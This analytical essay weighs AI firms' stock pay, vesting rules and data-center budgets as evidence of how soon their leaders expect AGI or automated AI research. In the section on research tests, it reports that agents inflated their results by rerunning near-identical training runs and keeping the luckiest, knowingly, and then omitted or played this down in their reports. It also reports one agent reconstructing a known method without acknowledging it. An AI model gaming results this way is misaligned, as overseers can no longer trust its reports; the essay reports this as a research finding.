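In November OpenAI reported that agents finished 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

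These figures are hard to reconcile with a system that handles several days of work alone. A three-day task contains about six four-hour pieces. If an agent had an independent 46 percent chance of finishing each piece, it would finish all six about 1 percent of the time. Real agents have better odds because they can go back and fix their mistakes, but the announcement's claim still depends heavily on the agents working "under human direction". It is believable if a researcher steps in when an agent gets stuck. The 2028 goal is for a system to work without that help, at least within a project.

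A missed target in March 2028 may also be hard to interpret. On the day of the announcement, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory. If OpenAI slows down, it could miss the target even if automating research proves as easy as it had hoped.

### What OpenAI pays

OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* gives a headcount of roughly 4,000, which implies a total of about $6 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI expected the same total for the year. Both outlets took their figures from the Wall Street Journal, so the match is not independent confirmation.

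That was 46 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Before going public, Palantir had paid out 33 percent of its revenue, Google 15 percent and Facebook 6 percent.

The average is a poor measure of a typical employee's pay, because a few very large grants can raise it a lot. If 100 people accounted for $20 million each, for example, the other 3,900 would average about $1.0 million. The average also covers everyone from researchers to sales staff.

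OpenAI's largest known payments to particular groups of staff were one-time bonuses for researchers and engineers in August 2025, some worth several million dollars, Calcalist reports. Meta had just hired more than 20 OpenAI employees, including ChatGPT co-creator Shengjia Zhao, according to TechSpot. The bonuses are therefore better evidence of Meta's offers than of any change in OpenAI's timeline.

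OpenAI's stock-based pay for 2026 can be estimated indirectly from two reported figures for its third-quarter operating loss. They differ by $2.6 billion, and the larger one includes stock-based pay. If such pay explains the whole difference, it was running at $10.4 billion a year and had fallen to 26 percent of revenue, because revenue grew faster.

OpenAI has told investors that it expects stock-based compensation to rise by about $3 billion a year through 2030, TechSpot reports. That would take it from $6 billion in 2025 to $21 billion in 2030. At the 2025 average per employee, $21 billion would pay 14,000 people, three and a half times the workforce used to calculate that average. OpenAI might instead pay fewer people more, so the projection doesn't necessarily mean it plans to hire that many. But the projection is hard to reconcile with an expectation that OpenAI will need far fewer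 employees after March 2028.

Two things weaken that evidence. OpenAI gave investors these projections in the summer of 2025, before it announced its research goals. The projections also cover the entire staff, and an automated AI researcher would not necessarily replace a salesperson or a lawyer.

OpenAI has also let new employees start earning their shares sooner. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, by Walker of Carta, which keeps share records for startups, describes the standard arrangement as a four-year schedule with a one-year cliff. Employees who leave within the first year get no shares. OpenAI cut the wait from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it in December, less than two months after Altman gave his dates.

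A company in a hurry might well end its vesting cliff, since that makes changing jobs less risky for the people it wants now. But Musk's xAI reportedly made a similar change that summer, and Fortune attributes OpenAI's decision to competition for staff. Ending the cliff also doesn't shorten the vesting schedule. A new hire who leaves after five months now keeps about a tenth of the grant, but one who stays until 2028 will have earned the same amount as under the old rule.

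### A grant made in January 2026

Suppose OpenAI gave a researcher $6 million in shares on January 1, 2026, to be earned in equal monthly amounts over the standard four years. By the end of March 2028, 27 of the 48 months will have passed, and the researcher will have earned 56 percent of the grant, or about $3.4 million at its original value. The other 44 percent, about $2.6 million, is for work after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher.

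| Grant made in | Earned by the end of March 2028 | Earned afterward |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 81% | 19% |
| January 2026 | 56% | 44% |
| January 2027 | 31% | 69% |
| January 2028 | 6% | 94% |

OpenAI isn't committed to paying the 44 percent, so it isn't necessarily a bet against the 2028 date. Employees who leave or lose their jobs normally forfeit the shares they haven't yet earned. If OpenAI no longer needed the employee in April 2028, it could end the job and keep the $2.6 million. A two-year grant of the same size would already have paid out in full. The four-year schedule is therefore cheaper for a company that expects to automate research early.

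The researcher carries the risk instead. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of losing the job in April 2028 should value the $6 million grant at about $4.7 million, and would need a package 28 percent larger to make up the difference. If OpenAI's researchers believed the company would automate their work and dismiss them by then, they should be asking for shorter vesting schedules. Those who accept four years may expect to keep their jobs, or may expect the shares they have already earned to become so valuable that losing the rest would hardly matter.

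Even if OpenAI let everyone keep their shares, the cost would be modest. If all 4,000 employees held this grant, the part they had not yet earned would be worth $10.5 billion, about 7 percent of the $150 billion a year that OpenAI planned in July to spend on computing.

### Why a company might pay researchers past 2028

Researchers may be most valuable just before AI can replace them. OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development in 2025, excluding its payments to Microsoft, according to the accounts Zitron obtained, so automating every research job would have saved at most that much a year. The larger gain would come from getting better models sooner. If an automated researcher were worth a hypothetical $2 billion a month to OpenAI, spending an extra $3 billion on pay would be worthwhile if it brought the system forward by two months. By this reasoning, pay should peak before March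 2028 and then fall. The August 2025 bonuses fit that pattern better than the projection to 2030 does.

A second motive is secrecy. A researcher who moves to a rival takes knowledge of what worked and, perhaps more usefully, what failed. That knowledge would be most useful to rivals in the months after OpenAI built an automated researcher, when they would be trying to copy it. Shares that employees earn in 2028 and 2029 give them a reason to stay then, even if they have little left to do. Big grants may also reward past work, because rivals base their offers on what a researcher has already achieved, and OpenAI has to match those offers.

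OpenAI says it wants an automated researcher that works under human supervision. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. If agents did 90 percent of the work on a project and people the rest, each hour of human work would support ten hours' worth of research, and a person who chose the wrong project would waste ten times as much. Researchers' pay could therefore rise after automation. This seems the simplest explanation for the four-year grants, because it requires no hidden motive and matches how OpenAI's researchers already work. The explanation would no longer hold if AI also became better than people at choosing projects.

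OpenAI's use of computing power gives some evidence of how much it values the combination. In mid-August the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing power a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. Udinmwen reports that the highest bills had reached $23,000 a day by November. At those prices, the heaviest users' agents cost more than the average employee's stock pay, which is about $6,000 per working day. OpenAI's own costs are lower than its list prices, but it was short of computing power and could have sold that capacity. It evidently thinks that agents help its researchers now, but this is little evidence of whether the agents could work alone by March 2028.

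Finally, OpenAI may doubt that it will meet its March 2028 target. That would explain its four-year grants, but so would each of the other motives, so the grants are almost no evidence of doubt. Grants made nearer the deadline will be more informative. If OpenAI made a standard grant in January 2028, 94 percent of it would be earned after March. A company that expected to need few researchers by then would probably offer cash or one-year grants instead, unless it relied on being able to dismiss people. If OpenAI lists its shares, American accounting rules will require it to disclose the average time left on unearned grants, so outsiders could see such a change.

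### What tests of automated research have found

InnovationEval, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, is the best direct test of the skill that the 2028 goal requires. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), an AI agent has to invent a new method of post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model after its initial training. The agent comes up with ideas, writes the code, runs experiments and decides when to stop. It has 3,000 hours on specialized chips and no internet access.

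Epoch compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models in the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper. SDPO improved on a strong existing method, and an agent's score was the share of that improvement it could match.

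Sol reached 35 percent on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest outcomes. According to their own records, they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them at all. A lab that can't trust an agent's report has to pay a researcher to check it.

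Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so Epoch could no longer test whether they could invent the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so these agents had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one.

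Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. "Far" may be too strong, because the test had only one target. Epoch compared the agents with a technique that had already succeeded, while most ideas human researchers try presumably fail. A good researcher with the same chips and no knowledge of SDPO might not have matched it either. A lab could also run a thousand agents and keep the best result, but it would have to identify that result, and the inflated reports make that harder.

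The results don't contradict OpenAI's September announcement, because InnovationEval tests independent discovery and an intern only has to do well-defined tasks under direction. They are relevant to the 2028 goal, and other studies have had similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a July experiment in which agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In November, five models fell short of the target on FrontierML, a set of 25 research challenges in which agents have twelve hours to design their own experiments and measures of success (Radar Digital, *FrontierML*, 2026).

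Epoch has also tested AI on work that its employees do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Three weeks later Epoch tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither met Epoch's standard for employees (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

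The strongest evidence for OpenAI's 2028 target comes from the labs. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, by itself from a fairly vague instruction. Anthropic has said that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. But post-training a model with established methods is closer to engineering than to discovery. METR, an organization that tests AI models, concluded that Sol does not make fully automated AI research possible, according to R&D World. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, AI systems were proposing and testing their own ideas in some projects by the end of November, while people still set priorities and judged the results.

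In December 2026 OpenAI still had almost sixteen months to reach its March 2028 goal. Agents still need to get better at choosing worthwhile ideas and reporting honestly on whether they worked, and none of these tests measures how fast they are improving at either. A leader at OpenAI could reasonably put the odds of meeting the goal at 50 percent, and so see an even chance of still needing a full research staff in 2029. That leader could offer four-year stock grants knowing that OpenAI would recover the unearned shares of anyone it had to let go.

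## Meta's researcher offers beside its data-center budget

OpenAI paid its August 2025 bonuses after Meta had begun offering a few AI researchers more than $100 million each. No company filing or published contract confirms any of the reported amounts. The best-supported report is from the New York Times, which relied on people who knew about the negotiations. It said Meta offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, perhaps $100 million of it in the first year, and that he accepted. Altman's claim that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million is weaker evidence, because he was competing for the same people and Meta's technology chief disputed it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta made another researcher an offer that might have reached $1.5 billion over six years, but Meta called that description inaccurate.

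### What a researcher has to add

A package of $250 million over four years costs $62.5 million a year. Meta expects capital spending of up to $145 billion in 2026, so one package equals about 0.04 percent of that amount. A hundred of them would cost $6.25 billion a year, or about 4 percent.

Those percentages are somewhat too low, because Meta uses many of the machines it buys to choose advertisements or run Facebook and Instagram, not for AI research. The table shows how much a researcher would have to raise the productivity of different amounts of computing power to earn back the pay. The two smaller amounts are hypothetical.

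| Computing affected each year | Gain that pays for one package | Gain that pays for a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| $145 billion | 0.04% | 4% |
| $20 billion | 0.3% | 31% |
| $2 billion | 3% | More than 300% |

A good researcher can plausibly achieve the gains in the middle column. The training method, the choice of data and how engineers divide the work among chips all affect how much computing power a model needs. Suppose a researcher has a 5 percent chance each year of finding a method that saves a tenth of a $20 billion computing bill. The expected saving is $100 million a year, above the $62.5 million. Hiring a hundred such researchers is harder to justify, because many of them would find the same improvements.

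This calculation doesn't depend on AGI. Meta could even recover the money from advertising. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.6 billion, or $258 billion at an annual rate. A researcher who raised that by 0.024 percent would bring in $62.5 million a year.

These figures set the most that Meta should be willing to pay. The price it has to pay depends on the next-highest bidder, and Google and OpenAI also have large computing budgets that a researcher could help them use better. Meta had another reason to bid high in 2025, because it was behind and its rivals' employees knew which methods worked. It did not release its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, until October 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

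### Why pay and capital spending are nearly one signal

If a large computing budget makes very large offers worthwhile, an observer who already knows the budget learns little from the offers. Suppose a budget like Meta's is twice as likely if a company's leader expects AGI soon, and so are nine-figure offers. An observer who starts at even odds and treats the two as independent would double the odds twice, to 4 to 1, and be 80 percent confident that the leader expects AGI soon. But if every company with that budget would make those offers, the offers add no evidence, and the observer should double the odds only once, to 2 to 1, or 67 percent confidence.

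Pay would be separate evidence if it were high relative to a company's computing power. OpenAI's stock-based pay in 2025 was about 35 cents for each dollar it paid Microsoft, mostly for computing. Meta's was running at about 20 cents per dollar of capital spending in 2026. But Meta's figure also covers its advertising staff, and the chips Meta buys last for years, while OpenAI's payments bought one year's use. The difference is therefore weak evidence of which company's leaders are more convinced of their AGI timelines.

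The timing of the payments may be more informative. If the New York Times reported the terms correctly, up to 40 percent of the $250 million could arrive in the first year, compared with 25 percent in an even four-year grant. A company in a hurry would pay early, but so would one whose recruit had other offers and could insist on early payment.

### When Meta's leaders expect superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, is vaguer about dates than Amodei or Altman. In a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that the rest of the decade would probably be decisive. Two months later he talked about building for superintelligence to arrive in three years or in five, but as an example rather than a forecast. In his 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he writes that people will be able to use "superintelligence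 beyond human capacity" in "the next few years".

Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI division, sounded more urgent in November 2026. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote, after an Anthropic researcher announced that he had used Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Wang meant AI that outperforms the best people in virtually every field, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). He also thought AI could soon do AI research by itself. He called the next year critical for how humanity handles the technology, which falls short of predicting that superintelligence will exist by the end of it.

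Zuckerberg describes a milder future than Amodei does, even though superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, as Revell (2026) also reported in July in *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed*. Zuckerberg promises in his essay that everyone will have a tutor, a coach and a personal agent, and Meta intends to offer free versions to billions of people. That would take enormous computing power even if the agents never became much better than people at anything, so Meta's budget could be sensible without superintelligence.

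### How likely early superintelligence has to be

In September 2025 Zuckerberg said on the Access podcast that an AI bubble was quite possible. He accepted that Meta might end up "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars", which he called very unfortunate, but he thought building too slowly was the greater risk. He gave the example, quoted in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025), of a company that builds on the assumption that superintelligence is five years away when it is possible in three. He said that company would be out of position for what he considers the most important technology in history.

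His argument compares two mistakes. Let p be the probability that superintelligence comes early, W the money Meta wastes if it builds fast and superintelligence doesn't come early, and L what Meta loses if it builds slowly and superintelligence does. Building fast is the better bet when:

p × L > (1 − p) × W, or p > W ÷ (W + L)

Zuckerberg put W at about $200 billion but gave no figure for L. One possible benchmark for L is Meta's market value. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that, according to a company filing, Meta could have sold about $700 billion of shares before Zuckerberg lost his majority of the votes. Since he holds 13.4 percent of the shares and 60.6 percent of the votes, that implies a market value of roughly $1.5 trillion.

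| Cost to Meta of being late | Lowest p that justifies building fast, if $200 billion is at risk | If Meta can recover half of it |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 50% | 33% |
| $1 trillion | 17% | 9% |
| $1.5 trillion | 12% | 6% |
| $5 trillion | 4% | 2% |

If being late would destroy Meta, Zuckerberg needs only a 12 percent chance of early superintelligence to justify the spending. The right-hand column may be more realistic, because Meta can use spare machines to improve its advertising. A leader who thinks superintelligence will probably take ten years or more could therefore still build as if it might take three.

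The weak point is L, because Meta could build fast and still lose to rivals that are also building fast, or build slowly and still win, perhaps by renting what it lacks later. Suppose superintelligence would be worth $5 trillion to Meta, and building early raises its chance of getting that money from 10 to 20 percent. Being late then costs $500 billion on average, and the probability of early superintelligence has to be at least 29 percent to justify building early. A large enough L can also justify almost any budget at almost any probability.

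Amodei faced the same uncertainty and bought computing capacity cautiously, because he thought a mistake could bankrupt Anthropic. Zuckerberg limited his own argument to "a company like Meta", Molla reports in *Zuckerberg*, and said Meta's survival did not depend on AI. Meta's advertising profits could explain the entire difference between the two companies' purchases, even if both men have the same expectations.

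Zuckerberg's spending is also weaker evidence of his AGI timeline than another leader's would be, because he has already made one very expensive bet on a distant technology and is more likely than most to make another without being sure of it. In 2021 he renamed the company for the metaverse, a virtual world where he expected people to work and socialize. Meta's virtual-reality division is still losing money, and the company is now moving some of that division's budget to AI.

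### Cuts to the AI division

Soon after the hiring campaign, Meta froze hiring in its new AI division while it reorganized the division, according to a company memo described by Windows Central. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division but spared the small group that included many of the expensive new hires.

Meta made those cuts but raised its capital spending from $19.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $34.9 billion a year later, or from 38 to 54 percent of revenue, so the cuts don't necessarily show lost confidence. They are also consistent with large pay offers, because having fewer researchers leaves more computing power for each. If 1,000 researchers share $20 billion of computing power a year, each has $20 million to work with, and if 500 share it, each has $40 million. Each remaining researcher can then test more ideas, though a discovery by one of them isn't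 necessarily worth more. Meta might also have cut the jobs simply because the division had grown disorganized, whatever Zuckerberg thought about superintelligence.

### Spending beyond what advertising brings in

By late 2026 Meta was betting more than Zuckerberg had described on the podcast. Free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later. Capital spending rose by $15.5 billion over that period, more than enough to account for the fall. A $10 billion legal settlement with the states halved the operating margin in the third quarter of 2026, but Meta will pay it over a decade.

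BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026) puts Meta's future spending commitments at about $825 billion. The leases and other contracts in its March accounts came to $421 billion. Unless the newer figure counts more kinds of contract, the total has nearly doubled in six months. If the amount at risk rose from $200 billion to $400 billion and being late still cost $1.5 trillion, the lowest probability that justifies building fast would rise from 12 to 21 percent. Continuing to build would then require somewhat more confidence than starting did, though Meta can no longer cancel some of the contracts.

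*Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta's directors saw forecasts in May 2026 that the company would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that fall. These forecasts are better evidence than Zuckerberg's essays because management prepared them for a decision about money, not for the public. They suggest Zuckerberg expects far more from AI than better-targeted advertisements, which Meta could have paid for out of its own profits, but they don't show when he expects it.

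In October Meta launched a share sale of about $35 billion. Meta said $22.5 billion of this was for ordinary shares under forward agreements, which let the company set the terms now and collect the cash later. The rest was for preferred shares that will convert into ordinary ones. Meta also plans to sell up to $60 billion of new nonvoting shares in 2027. Together, the two sales would raise up to about $95 billion, roughly two thirds of one year's capital budget.

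As with Anthropic's offering, a leader who expects superintelligence soon should be reluctant to sell shares before it arrives. The committee of directors that approved Meta's non-voting shares was instead concerned with reaching investors before rivals did. It wrote that "timing is important to secure capital before competitors saturate various funding options", and named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies raising money. It also said that Meta had enough capital for its current needs. Hurrying to raise money ahead of rivals would make sense on a two-year or a ten-year timeline.

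Zuckerberg told the committee that he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power. He has kept control of the company since he founded it, so his position doesn't show that he expects to control a superintelligence, though it would fit that expectation. He also wanted to be able to sell shares for his philanthropy and a possible California wealth tax without giving up votes.

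### Pay in 2026

Meta recorded $21 billion of stock-based compensation in the first nine months of 2026, an annual rate of $28 billion. It does not report researchers' pay separately, so these accounts can't confirm the 2025 offers, but they do suggest a limit on how common such offers were. If Meta paid entirely in shares, a hundred packages of $250 million over four years would account for 22 percent of the annual total, a large share for a hundred people among tens of thousands of employees. Ten packages would account for about 2 percent, too little to notice in the total.

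Meta used to buy back stock to offset the new shares it gave staff. It spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025, enough to cover about ten weeks of capital spending at the 2026 rate, but by October 2026 it had bought none for four quarters in a row. Meta also plans to pay employees with the non-voting shares, and Hoffman (2026), in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*, expects it to use them to recruit AI stars. Meta can then keep making very large offers without diverting cash from its data centers or diluting Zuckerberg's voting power, so future offers will be even weaker evidence of when he expects superintelligence.

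## Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft: the largest budgets and what their leaders forecast

Meta mostly builds data centers for its own products. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also rent computers to other businesses, and they spend more than Meta. Their leaders disagree widely about AGI. One Microsoft executive expects AI to automate most office tasks by 2027, while Amazon's chief executive gives no date for AGI. If short timelines drive spending, Microsoft should be straining its finances more than Amazon.

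### Budgets for 2026 and 2027

| Company | Plan for 2026, early in the year | Plan for 2026, October | Guidance for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | "meaningfully more" |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | "increase significantly" |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (an outside estimate) | $170 billion | Faster spending in the first half |

Most of these figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Fitzgerald thinks the three companies and Meta will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. Deutsche Bank expected Alphabet alone to spend about $325 billion that year and $365 billion to $370 billion in 2028 (李, *谷歌重磅财报夜，Capex指引有望上调*). On that forecast, Alphabet's budget would grow by more than 60 percent in 2027 but only about 13 percent in 2028.

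Some of the money has little to do with AI models, such as the part of Amazon's budget that pays for robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

In July 2026, Microsoft lowered its estimate of 2026 capital spending to $175 billion, partly because of an accounting change. Microsoft (2026) told investors that it would now assume its data centers last 25 years instead of 15. American companies commonly treat a lease as a purchase on credit, and count it as capital spending, if it covers at least 75 percent of a building's life. A 15-year lease used to cover a data center's whole assumed life but now covers only 60 percent of it, so many of Microsoft's future leases will no longer count as capital spending. The company said its plans had not otherwise changed. In October, it cut the estimate by another $5 billion because suppliers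 were late in delivering capacity.

### What the leaders forecast

| Leader | When | Forecast | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | February 2026, Financial Times | Within 12 to 18 months, so by August 2027 | AI fully automates most tasks that office workers do at a computer |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | January 2026, Davos | 50 percent chance by the end of the decade | AI with all the cognitive abilities that people have |
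| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Alphabet | June 2025, Lex Fridman's podcast | Probably slightly after 2030 | AGI, though he thought progress by 2030 would make the definition unimportant |
| Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft | February 2025, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | No date | He would look for 10 percent growth in the world economy |
| Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon | October 2026, call with investors | No date for AGI; five to ten years for his milestone | $1 trillion of yearly revenue at AWS, Amazon's cloud business |

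All of these statements except Jassy's are older than the October budgets, so some of the men may have changed their minds since. The milestones also differ. Suleyman's date is the earliest, but it is for AI that can do most office tasks, which could still lack some of the abilities Hassabis requires. Nadella's test is closer to transformative AI than to AGI, and he called companies' own announcements of AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

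Jassy's forecast doesn't require AGI. AWS had annualized sales of $184 billion in the third quarter, and he expects them to grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. At 40 percent a year, AWS would reach $1 trillion in about five years. If growth slowed to 14 percent a year after 2028, it would take ten years. Amodei, by contrast, expects AI companies' combined revenue to reach the trillions before 2030.

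Microsoft's plans fit Nadella's caution better than Suleyman's date. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Nadella calls the spread of AI through large companies "a decade-long thing" and says Microsoft aims to match leading models within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost. A company would be unwise to follow half a year behind if it thought the first lab to automate AI research would keep widening its lead. But Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it would share in the gains if OpenAI were that lab.

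Fitzgerald found no mentions of superintelligence on Amazon's or Alphabet's October calls. That is weak evidence of doubt, because the calls are for shareholders, who had just learned that both companies were spending more cash than they earned.

### Whether earlier forecasts go with heavier spending

The table lists the three companies and Meta in order of forecast, with the earliest first and any without one last. The spending figures are for the third quarter of 2026, except Amazon's share of cash flow, which covers the twelve months to September.

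| Company | Earliest forecast by a leader | Capital spending | Share of revenue | Share of cash from operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Most office tasks by August 2027 | $45.2 billion | 49% | 78% |
| Meta | Superintelligence in "the next few years" | $34.9 billion | 54% | 106% |
| Alphabet | Even odds of AGI by 2030 | $51.4 billion | 40% | 121% |
| Amazon | None | $75.9 billion | 38% | 125% |

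The two companies with the earlier forecasts spend more relative to revenue, but the order of the three companies is exactly reversed when spending is measured against cash flow. Cash flow is the more useful measure here because it shows how much of its available money a company is putting into data centers. Revenue is harder to compare, since Amazon's includes groceries and other goods that it sells at thin margins, while much of Microsoft's comes from software that costs little to copy.

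The cash-flow ranking isn't exact either. Alphabet's share over the full twelve months was about 89 percent, calculated from figures in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon's comes from *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (Newsroom America, 2026). Microsoft is last on either basis, and it has also increased its spending the least. Its capital spending grew 30 percent from $34.9 billion in the same quarter of 2025 (Directions on Microsoft, 2025), compared with 80 percent growth at Meta and more than 110 percent at Alphabet and Amazon. The change in lease accounting and the late deliveries explain some of that difference.

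Microsoft also returned $10.2 billion to its shareholders in the quarter, while Alphabet bought back no shares and sold $12.4 billion of new ones. If Nadella shared Suleyman's forecast, he should have wanted to spend the $10.2 billion on computing instead. But Microsoft was waiting for capacity it had already ordered, so it may not have been able to spend the money sooner.

Four companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the AI labs' spending doesn't show one either. OpenAI paid Microsoft $1.32 for every dollar of revenue in 2025. Anthropic spent about 48 cents per dollar of revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026, although Amodei's forecasts have been at least as early as Altman's.

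### Cloud orders as an explanation

All three companies have far more orders than they can fill. A backlog is the value of signed customer contracts that a company has not yet recorded as revenue.

- Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion at the end of September, including software subscriptions.
- AWS had $578 billion, according to 鲍, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.
- Alphabet had $567.7 billion, as Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports.

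These orders add up to about $1.8 trillion, or three times what the companies plan to spend on capital in 2026. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reports that customers had booked AWS's capacity for 2026 and most of 2027.

A rough calculation shows that Amazon's budget could earn a respectable return without AGI, as long as customers keep wanting what they already buy. Growth of 40 percent in 2027 would add about $74 billion to AWS's yearly revenue. At AWS's third-quarter operating margin of 39 percent, that would bring in about $28 billion of extra profit, a yearly return of 13 percent on the whole $220 billion budget. This estimate may be too high, because AWS has not yet recorded most of the cost of its newest machines. But the calculation also understates the return by charging AWS for the part of the budget that goes to warehouses and satellites.

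Some of those customers, however, are AI labs that may be buying because they expect AGI. Microsoft's figures imply that OpenAI accounted for at least $217 billion, or about a third, of its $678 billion backlog in June 2026. The total backlog had grown 84 percent in a year, from about $368 billion, while the part excluding OpenAI had grown 25 percent, to at most $461 billion. At Amazon, commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic could make up as much as 43 percent of the backlog, and Anthropic's commitments to Google equal about a fifth of Alphabet's.

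Demand for cloud computing therefore depends partly on the AI labs' expectations about AGI. Jassy doesn't have to share Amodei's expectations to build for Anthropic, as long as he thinks Anthropic will pay. If the labs' expectations turn out to be wrong and they can't pay, the cloud companies will still own the machines built for the labs.

Microsoft has tried to limit this risk. Nadella said in October that selling a lot of capacity to four customers was "not a business as far as I'm concerned", and that he would rather wait for a wider range of buyers. In July he said that executives were reading about 1873, when a railroad boom ended in a financial panic. His finance chief, Amy Hood, said Microsoft could slow its chip purchases if demand fell. Chips and other short-lived equipment made up about 75% of its capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier.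 A company that doubted early AGI would buy against signed orders and keep the option to slow down, but so might a company that expected early AGI and already had customers waiting.

Cloud orders explain less of Alphabet's spending. In February its finance chief said most of the 2026 budget would go to computing for Google DeepMind and cloud customers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Alphabet didn't say how it would divide the money between them. DeepMind's share would be better evidence of what Alphabet's leaders expect, because no customer has ordered it, though DeepMind's models also improve Google's search engine and other products.

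Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was paying some departing researchers in Britain to stay away from competitors for up to a year. This practice is more useful to an employer who expects AGI soon, because a year is half of a two-year race to AGI but only a tenth of a ten-year one. But banks and hedge funds do the same to protect ordinary trade secrets, so it is only weak evidence of what DeepMind expects.

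### What the assumed life of a chip reveals

Alphabet spreads the cost of most servers and network equipment over six years, which is how long it expects to use them. It spent about 65 percent of its third-quarter infrastructure money on this equipment. If it spends $200 billion in 2026 in roughly the same proportions, it will buy about $130 billion of servers and network equipment. The table shows how different assumptions about the equipment's useful life would affect Alphabet's accounts.

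| Assumed life | Expense each year | Value left in the accounts after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | $43 billion | $43 billion |
| Four years | $33 billion | $65 billion |
| Six years | $22 billion | $87 billion |

If Alphabet assumed its chips would last six years instead of three, it would report about $22 billion more profit in each of the first three years. But if new chips made the old ones worthless after two years, it would have to write off the remaining $87 billion.

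The six-year estimate implies that Alphabet expects a server bought in 2026 to be worth running in 2032. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI will soon design chips so much better that the old ones earn less than their electricity costs. But it is compatible with AGI by 2028 if AGI makes computing power so scarce that companies keep every working machine.

Companies' changes to their estimates of server life don't clearly match their leaders' forecasts. At the start of 2025 Amazon, which has no stated AGI date, cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. At about the same time Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years, although its founder was about to announce that superintelligence was in sight. Both changes affected reported profit, which gives executives another reason to care about the estimates.

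Alphabet's depreciation expense rose by 49 percent in the year to the third quarter, while its capital spending rose by 114 percent. Much of the cost of the boom will therefore reduce profits over the next few years rather than now, so current profits are a poor guide to whether the spending is paying off.

### Long bonds and leases

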